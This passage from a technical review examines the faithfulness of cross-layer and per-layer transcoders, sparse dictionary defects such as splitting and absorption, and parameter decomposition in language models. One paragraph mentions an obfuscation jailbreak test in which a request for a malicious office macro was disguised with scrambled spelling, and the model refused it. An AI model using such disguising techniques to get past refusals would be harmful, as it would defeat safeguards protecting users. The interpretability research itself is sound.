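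To check whether the verb-list latents were specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls without them. The latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. When the researchers multiplied the latents' activations by −0.7, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence containing a list of verbs, the same change shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

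This is good evidence that the latents' directions affect verb forms in general. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches "sell", because reversing a late latent that promotes certain tokens will change the prediction, whatever activated the latent. The test doesn't establish that the grammar latents get their input from the earlier verbs, as the PLT graph suggests. Lange and colleagues admit that the CLT's account could be correct, and that the model may use a shallow lookup while the PLTs show structure that isn't there.

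One reader suggested a simpler interpretation, that this particular CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the loss generally biases CLTs toward missing features in the middle layers, and that the team was working on further cases. One example is not enough to distinguish a general bias from one incomplete dictionary. Training several CLTs of different sizes and checking whether any of them learns a verb-list latent would help. Lange also said the team could not explain why CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case for a lookup table.

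### Per-layer transcoders can invent steps too

PLTs can also learn mechanisms that the network doesn't have, so they are not a neutral standard for judging CLTs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, gives a single-layer example. The network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two neurons, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on sparse random vectors recovers these neurons almost exactly.

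Olah then made one input far more common than it would be by chance. This input, the vector $p$, is 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that responded to $p$ and wrote $p$, although the network does not treat $p$ differently from other inputs. The latents for the three individual coordinates shifted so that they were inactive on $p$. As in the Boolean network, this lowers the tanh penalty. Three latents that each write with strength 1 add $3 \times 0.76 = 2.28$, while one latent that writes to all three coordinates adds 0.94. Olah found that the extra latents formed when the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty was high enough.

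The extra latent is correct on $p$ but generalises differently from the network. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to all three coordinates. On $(1,1,1)$, both the latent and the network give $(1,1,1)$. On $(0.9,1,1)$, the network gives $(0.9,1,1)$, but the latent gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$, because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

A vast number of software files contain the MIT licence in almost identical form, so transcoder training data may repeat it too. A transcoder might therefore memorise the licence even if the language model had not. Latents that memorise text are accurate when the model also memorises it, but examining the transcoder alone can't show whether the model does. There is some reason to take the PLT account of the licence seriously, because training also rewards PLTs for memorising repeated text, yet they still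 produced latents for general grammar. The comparison is only suggestive, because the PLTs and the CLT came from different training runs.

Olah argues that a single-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it has to predict the true result of each step after a single nonlinear operation. By analogy, two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. A CLT also has to match every MLP's output, but it need not compute that output from the MLP's own input. This freedom allowed the CLT to skip the second step in the Boolean network.

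### Changing a latent without counting it twice

Researchers can test a graph by changing latents in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. This is awkward with a CLT latent because the latent writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting its decoder vector at each of those layers as the model runs can count its effect twice.

The table shows the results of trying different ways to remove one latent from the Boolean network. It is the first-layer latent that is active on $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and writes $e = 1$, $g = 1$ and $i = 1$.

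| Change to the network | $e$ and $g$ after the first MLP | $i$ after the second MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the latent's writes at both layers as the model runs | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Constrained patching of both MLPs | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Constrained patching of the first MLP only | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the second MLP no longer receives $e$ and $g$, so it already writes 0. The researcher then also subtracts the latent's contribution of 1, leaving $i$ at −1. The same would happen with an amplified feature, since an MLP that amplifies Copenhagen adds less of it once an earlier layer's Copenhagen vector is gone.

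Constrained patching avoids subtracting a latent's contribution twice by using MLP outputs recorded in an unmodified run. The researcher chooses a range of layers, subtracts the contribution from each recorded output in that range, and fixes the outputs at the resulting values, so the MLPs there cannot respond to the change. The model then runs normally from the end of the range.

The last two rows show a drawback of this. If the range covers both MLPs, the researcher sets $i$ to 0 directly, so the result would be the same whether or not the second MLP depended on the first. If the range ends after the first MLP, the second one runs and gives 0. The CLT's description implies that $i$ would stay at 1, since the latent's contribution to the second MLP's output is still in place. This mismatch appears only with the shorter range, and it exposes the missing step.

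Ameisen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their tests. Their research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the latents for "Analytics" act mostly through latents at layer 13 and beyond that promote the letters of the acronym. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" latents should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the patched range extends further, because the later latents can no longer change in response. The researchers also tried iterative patching, which recalculates the latents inside the range after each change. This captures the knock-on effects, but repeatedly encoding and decoding the latents can let errors build up.

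Checking a direct link in a graph is also a weak test of the model. With attention patterns held fixed, as they were in these experiments, changing one latent affects another through a fixed linear calculation. If the range ends at the second latent's layer, the predicted effect is guaranteed. When a graph suggests that latent A activates B and that B activates C, the change in B after suppressing A is almost guaranteed, so the useful test is the change in C.

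### How closely the effects match

As a broader check on their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output. A latent's total influence in the graph, summed over all paths, predicted this change better than its activation or its direct link to the output did. They also compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with how much the second changed when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, although some of that agreement may come from direct links that were bound to be confirmed.

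A more demanding check makes the same change in the model and in the local replacement model, which is corrected to match the model exactly on one prompt. The researchers added random directions or latents' encoder vectors to the residual stream, or altered earlier latents. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because if two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times the squared length of either. So at one layer's distance, the replacement model gets the size of the effect about right, but the direction is off by about 37 degrees.

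Over further layers, the direction of the effects gradually becomes less accurate, but their size can be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the local replacement model fixes the numbers that layer normalisation divides by, so nothing stops a disturbance from growing. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs and lower squared error one layer after the change. But in the largest PLT replacement models, errors grew slightly faster over the next several layers, possibly because a CLT's cross-layer decoders give errors fewer steps to accumulate.

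These results suggest that CLTs are not much less faithful than PLTs on average. The results are less informative about skipped steps, because a feature the CLT skips has no latent to change. A random direction in the residual stream could disturb such a feature, but only slightly and along with everything else. In the case studies, the researchers also often changed several latents at once and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect. In many cases they reversed activations or pushed them well beyond their normal values, because setting them to zero did too little. They describe this validation as very coarse.

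### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising next step is to change the sparsity penalty. Summing the decoder norms of each layer, instead of taking the norm of the concatenated vector, would reduce the penalty's bias toward latents that write to many layers. They had not trained a CLT this way. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how L0 varied between layers, but the range of decoder norms grew, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh function.

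The change may have done so little because the tanh levels off at large norms, so it hardly matters how the norms are combined. In the Boolean network, a latent that writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ has a summed norm of $1.41 + 1 = 2.41$, and $\tanh(2.41)$ is 0.98. Writing $i$ from the first layer would then add 0.10 to the penalty, up from 0.05 but still far below the 0.76 that a separate latent would add. With a much smaller constant inside the tanh, the function would be nearly linear, and writing $i$ from the first layer would add almost as much as a separate latent. But the penalty would then also shrink the activations of strong latents, which the tanh is meant to avoid. The reader suggested a separate penalty on decoder norms.

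Another proposal is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, but Lange and colleagues worry that this could force a CLT to create latents for layers that do very little. Zhuo and colleagues tested what amounts to an extreme version by comparing their method with a CLT that used exactly ten latents at every layer. The fixed allocation gave a lower replacement score (0.577 against 0.617) and almost the same completeness score (0.894 against 0.902). The lower replacement score is not necessarily a worse result, since skipping a real step can raise it. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether either CLT kept more of the model's intermediate steps.

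Researchers could also limit how far a latent can write, for example to the next five layers. In an 80-layer model this would require about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, saving a lot of computation. The limit should prevent the longest jumps, but it would not have helped in the Boolean network, whose two steps are in neighbouring layers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could still skip steps inside its window. They also suggest rewarding latents whose activations follow those of the actual neurons at each layer, but they report no results for this.

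Olah's approach works on the mechanism more directly. It compares the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, the matrices that describe how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute value network, the true matrix at $p$ has ones on the diagonal for the first three coordinates and zeros everywhere else. The memorising latent in the example above fills the whole three-by-three block with ones. Training can penalise the difference at modest cost by multiplying both matrices by the same random vector $v$ and comparing the results:

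$$\mathbb{E}_v \,\big\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v\big\|_2^2.$$

Adding this term removed the memorising latent in Olah's experiment, although the latents for the three coordinates were still slightly off. A similar term would probably penalise the shortcut in the Boolean network, because on true inputs the second MLP's output depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, while a CLT with no active latents at that layer predicts no dependence on them.

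Olah points out two difficulties. A transcoder could learn to satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active, which would add little to the sparsity loss. An exact match might also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, activating that feature makes the output slightly sensitive to all the others, and a transcoder that reproduced this sensitivity would copy the side effects of superposition. The note tests the method only on the single-layer network.

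## Dictionary failures that remain when the dictionary spans layers

Only a dictionary whose latents write across layers can skip a step in the computation between them. Other defects were first found in dictionaries trained at a single site. Some latents are too narrow, others change with the random seed, and part of the activation has no latent at all. Critics of single-layer dictionaries could blame these defects on the single site, since an SAE that receives only part of a feature may well break it into odd pieces. If so, a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder (CLT) should reduce them. Researchers have checked this for only a few of the defects, and those mostly remain.

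### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when several latents divide up the inputs on which one feature is active. In absorption, a latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that contain the feature, because a more specific latent makes its contribution instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

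Splitting can occur without several layers. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which all the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, constructed at random, had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every sparsity weight up to about 7. The extra latents presumably fitted the random scatter inside each cloud.

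Absorption doesn't need several layers either, as Chanin and colleagues showed with a small construction. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" as $w_1$ and "is the word *short*" as $w_2$, which are perpendicular directions of length one. The second feature never occurs without the first. Consider a dictionary with two latents:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat h = z_1 w_1 + z_2\,(w_2 + \delta w_1).$$

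The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On the word "short", $z_1$ is $1-\delta$ and $z_2$ is 1, so the activations sum to $2-\delta$. This sum is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where $z_1$, the latent for S-words, does not activate on "short".

In this construction the second decoder column grows longer, which SAE training usually prevents. Crosscoders and CLTs allow it but include the decoder norms in the penalty, so absorption may not lower the penalty for them. The table gives the penalty on the word "short", before multiplying by $\lambda$, assuming each feature has length 1 at every layer the latents write to. The constant inside the tanh is 1.

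| Penalty | Separate latents ($\delta = 0$) | Absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, sum of norms, one layer | 2 | 1.41 |
| Crosscoder, sum of norms, nine layers | 18 | 12.7 |
| CLT, tanh of the joined norm, one layer | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| CLT, tanh of the joined norm, nine layers | 1.99 | 1.00 |

Absorption lowers the penalty in every row. With the CLT penalty, the reduction grows from 0.63 to 0.99 as the latents write to more layers, because the tanh then counts each active latent as almost 1. So spanning layers doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, though this arithmetic doesn't show how often absorption occurs in trained CLTs.

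The best evidence of absorption in a language model comes from single-layer SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", while a latent for that particular word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the units of a model's raw output scores), while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size, but the test covers only first-letter spelling and relies on hand-set thresholds.

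Ameisen and colleagues tested directly for splitting in a CLT, using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A latent that meant "say *during*" would be active on all twelve, but each latent was active on only some of them, and latents became less general as the CLT grew. These latents could write to every later layer, so confinement to a single layer can't explain why none of them covered all the prompts.

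The model may have several features that lead to "during" in different kinds of sentence, in which case narrow latents would be correct. But splitting changes with dictionary size while the model stays the same, which is evidence against this as a full explanation. A larger dictionary may still separate real features that a smaller one had merged. The test also has no per-layer baseline, so it doesn't show whether cross-layer decoders made splitting better or worse.

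The most successful remedy so far changes the training objective, not the layers the dictionary covers. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include it. Because the smallest set must work without the specialised latents outside it, training favours general latents there. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced first-letter absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. Absorption in these SAEs was therefore largely a product of the objective. However, researchers impose the nesting, and the model may not organise its features that way.

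### Different sizes and different seeds

If latents matched the network's features one to one, a larger dictionary would contain the latents of a smaller one plus some that the smaller one had missed. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding the latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed something. But latents in the larger SAE seemed to be combinations of simpler units. The researchers trained a second, much smaller SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it explained 55% of their variance with about four active units per column. This test examines only decoder directions, so it can't establish whether the model uses the original latents or the second SAE's units.

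Dictionaries of the same size differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents reappeared with another seed. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active latents depended more on the seed than those trained with the older L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. But Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents each and found a close match for 94% of them. The studies used different models and matching rules, but dictionary size probably accounts for some of the gap.

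Unstable latents may still carry real information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one reappears in another run. Stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and the effect on the model's predictions. Unstable latents each contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run.

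For example, one run might cover a plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can represent any point in the plane, but no latent in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other. In a test with a cutoff of 0.7, none of the latents would count as shared.

No published study seems to repeat the seed test on crosscoders or report a comparable figure for CLTs. The results might depend on what later layers do with the plane. If they only pass it along, both sets of latents describe every layer equally well, and training a dictionary that spans layers can produce either set, just as training an SAE can. If a later MLP responds to one particular direction in the plane, predicting its output favors latents along that direction, and a CLT could be more stable than an SAE. Crosscoders may gain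 less, at least if they resemble the standard one that Demou and colleagues trained on Pythia 410M, whose latent activations depended mainly on about two of the eight layers it covered.

Seed dependence is weak evidence for either side until someone runs the test. It shows that the training objective has many solutions of similar quality, but adding layers might rule some of them out.

### Errors, inactive latents and attention

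In attribution graphs, error corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there. The shorter paths of CLT graphs contain fewer error nodes, but this doesn't help when the dictionary has no latents for the text. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for a malicious office macro with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had activated the latents for refusal.

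More latents reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to open SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With $n$ latents, the unexplained share of the variance was about

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of latents would bring it below 18.6%. This floor is extrapolated from one family of SAEs, so another method might get below it. Features spread over layers probably don't cause the floor, because an SAE only has to reconstruct the vector at its own site, whichever layers contributed to it.

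Part of the error may come from features that aren't single directions. Language models can represent days of the week as a circle in a plane, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a character's position within a line along a curve. Sparse dictionaries tend to cover such a curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that describing such shapes took far more latents than the number of dimensions the shapes occupied. This problem comes from the structure of the model but not from its layers, so a dictionary that spans layers still has it. A CLT latent can write a different vector to each layer, but at any one layer it writes along a single line.

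Graphs also omit latents that matter because they are off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" latents. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to know what switched the "can't answer" latents off, but the graph contains only active latents. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented name, "Michael Batkin". This method works if the researcher already has a hypothesis to test.

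The most serious gap concerns attention. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Transformers do this with induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. But CLT graphs keep the attention pattern fixed, so the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku omits this reason and contains only edges from latents for "Sally" to latents that promote saying "Sally".

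The same happened when the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three latents that were active on correct options in multiple-choice questions and confirmed through interventions that these latents were important, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They call graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

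Cross-layer decoders can't explain attention scores, because each score depends on two tokens at once. If $q$ is the vector at the attending token and $k$ the vector at a token it might attend to, the score has the form $q^{\top} M k$ for some fixed matrix $M$. Writing each vector as a sum of latents turns the score into a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform a function together, which would make each head's pattern misleading in isolation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on attention layers could reduce the number of pairs. Per-layer transcoders in the same kind of graph have this gap too, because it arises from how the method handles attention.

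### Latents that copy neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are dot products of the input with two weight vectors, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. When $a_i$ is large and positive, the neuron responds approximately to the sum of the two weight vectors. When it is large and negative, it responds to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units that write in opposite directions. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron.

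In 13 open per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron copies were a minority of the latents but accounted for roughly half or more of all activations in late layers. In Gemma 3, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the largest. They also made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. They were less common in early layers.

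The copies also accounted for most of the similarity between the transcoders and the MLPs. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It stayed at about 0.3 when the researchers kept only the neuron copies, and fell to about 0.05 when they kept only the other latents.

They then trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds at the same layer and counted the latents that reappeared:

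| Latents in the dictionary | Reappeared with another seed | Share of the dictionary | Neuron copies among those that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A dictionary thirty times as large yielded only about twice as many stable latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the number of stable latents, 22,000, is close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. The similarity may be a coincidence, because fewer than half of those latents match a neuron.

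Incomplete training explains some of the instability. In the transcoder that kept the 64 largest latents on each token, latents that did not copy neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions after training, so many were partly leftovers of the initial weights. Neuron copies had turned almost completely away from their starting directions. In a transcoder with JumpReLU, most latents that were ever active had moved a long way, so the problem depends on the training setup. The starting point can also determine the result. With encoders initialised to neuron directions, 92% of latents stayed fairly close to a neuron through training, compared with 11% after a random start.

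The remaining latents still have some value. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each. The transcoder's best latent responded to the phrase in 76% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. On a prompt that asks for the meaning of the Russian word for "red", the model activated several neurons with mixed meanings, and some latents combined them into a cleaner unit for red. The researchers doubt that the model itself uses all such units, but in this example the dictionary did what its designers intended.

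Their evidence that the other latents are artifacts is also mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 neurons at layer 18 do most of the computation when the model adds two numbers, and 87 latents of one transcoder write to the same part of the output. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers concluded that the 24 are artifacts of training. But with the 63 already removed, removing the 24 as well lowered accuracy from 75% to 31%, so they seem to carry some of the same information as the 63.

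The study tested CLTs only in a preliminary way, on two open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, the researchers calculated the share of its decoder's squared norm that went to later layers. A latent that writes equally to its own layer and four later ones has a score of 0.8. Latents whose encoders were closer to a neuron tended to have lower scores, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Latents unlike any neuron mostly scored above 0.8. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model.

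The same correlation would appear if CLTs worked as intended. A feature that neurons in several layers compute together should not match any one neuron, and its latent should write to several layers. A latent that merges an amplification chain would also score high. Distinguishing these cases from artifacts would require either the Jacobian and repeated-seed tests that the researchers ran on PLTs or a comparison of each latent with combinations of neurons from all the layers it writes to. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their CLT results don't settle the matter.

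The findings for PLTs weaken one argument for dictionaries in general. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse than transcoders of either kind when the researchers zeroed weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result, then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the strongest neurons. With that correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionaries can resolve superposition among neurons within a layer, but are cautiously optimistic about finding features spread over several layers by grouping neurons in attribution graphs.

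### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components instead of learning a dictionary of its activations. Each component is meant to do one job, and the components must add up to the original weights. On any input, a few of them should be enough to produce the network's output. A component can in principle include parts of several weight matrices, so researchers don't have to assume that a mechanism stays within one layer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered components that spanned several MLPs in small networks this way.

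The current version of parameter decomposition for language models is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each reading one direction and writing one direction. For every token, each subcomponent gets an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and its strength may take any value from $g$ to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 0 can be removed entirely. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of strengths that changes the network's output most, and VPD adjusts the subcomponents to make such changes small.

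This requirement makes splitting difficult. Suppose a matrix contains one rank-one piece, $w$, which the network uses in both legal and medical text. A split would produce two copies, $A = w$ for legal text and $B = w$ for medical text. The pieces must sum to $w$, so there must also be a third, $C = -w$. On legal text only $A$ is important, and removing both $B$ and $C$ correctly leaves $w$. But if the adversary removes $C$ and keeps $B$, the result is $2w$, so the split fails. Transcoder training does not test what would happen if inactive latents switched on.

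The results fit this argument. Shi and colleagues report that VPD split about 28 million parameters of a four-layer language model into 38,912 subcomponents. When they ran it with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, the number ever used stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. In both PLTs and CLTs on the same model, larger dictionaries had more latents in use. This is the most direct evidence that splitting in transcoders comes from their training objective, and that cross-layer decoders don't prevent it. However, VPD's developers made the comparison themselves, at only two dictionary sizes, and a stable count doesn't prove that each component is right.

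VPD also covers attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that subcomponents of attention layers have specific, interpretable roles and typically span several heads. It describes the calculation of attention patterns as interactions between pairs of subcomponents, a step that CLT graphs leave out. It also reports editing the model's parameters by hand to change how the model works.

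VPD has met its own requirement only in part. After 320 steps of adversarial search, removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still changed the model's output drastically. The whole language model has about 67 million parameters, compared with 2 to 27 billion for the Gemma 2 models that have open dictionaries. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit. They also note that all these methods assume mechanisms combine by simple addition in the weights, an assumption Olah and colleagues have questioned.

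Each VPD subcomponent lies within a single weight matrix, so researchers must group subcomponents to find a mechanism that spans several layers. In the small trained networks, they could check the groups because they knew the networks' functions in advance. They don't know a language model's functions in advance, so they would have to test each proposed group by intervening on the layers it connects.
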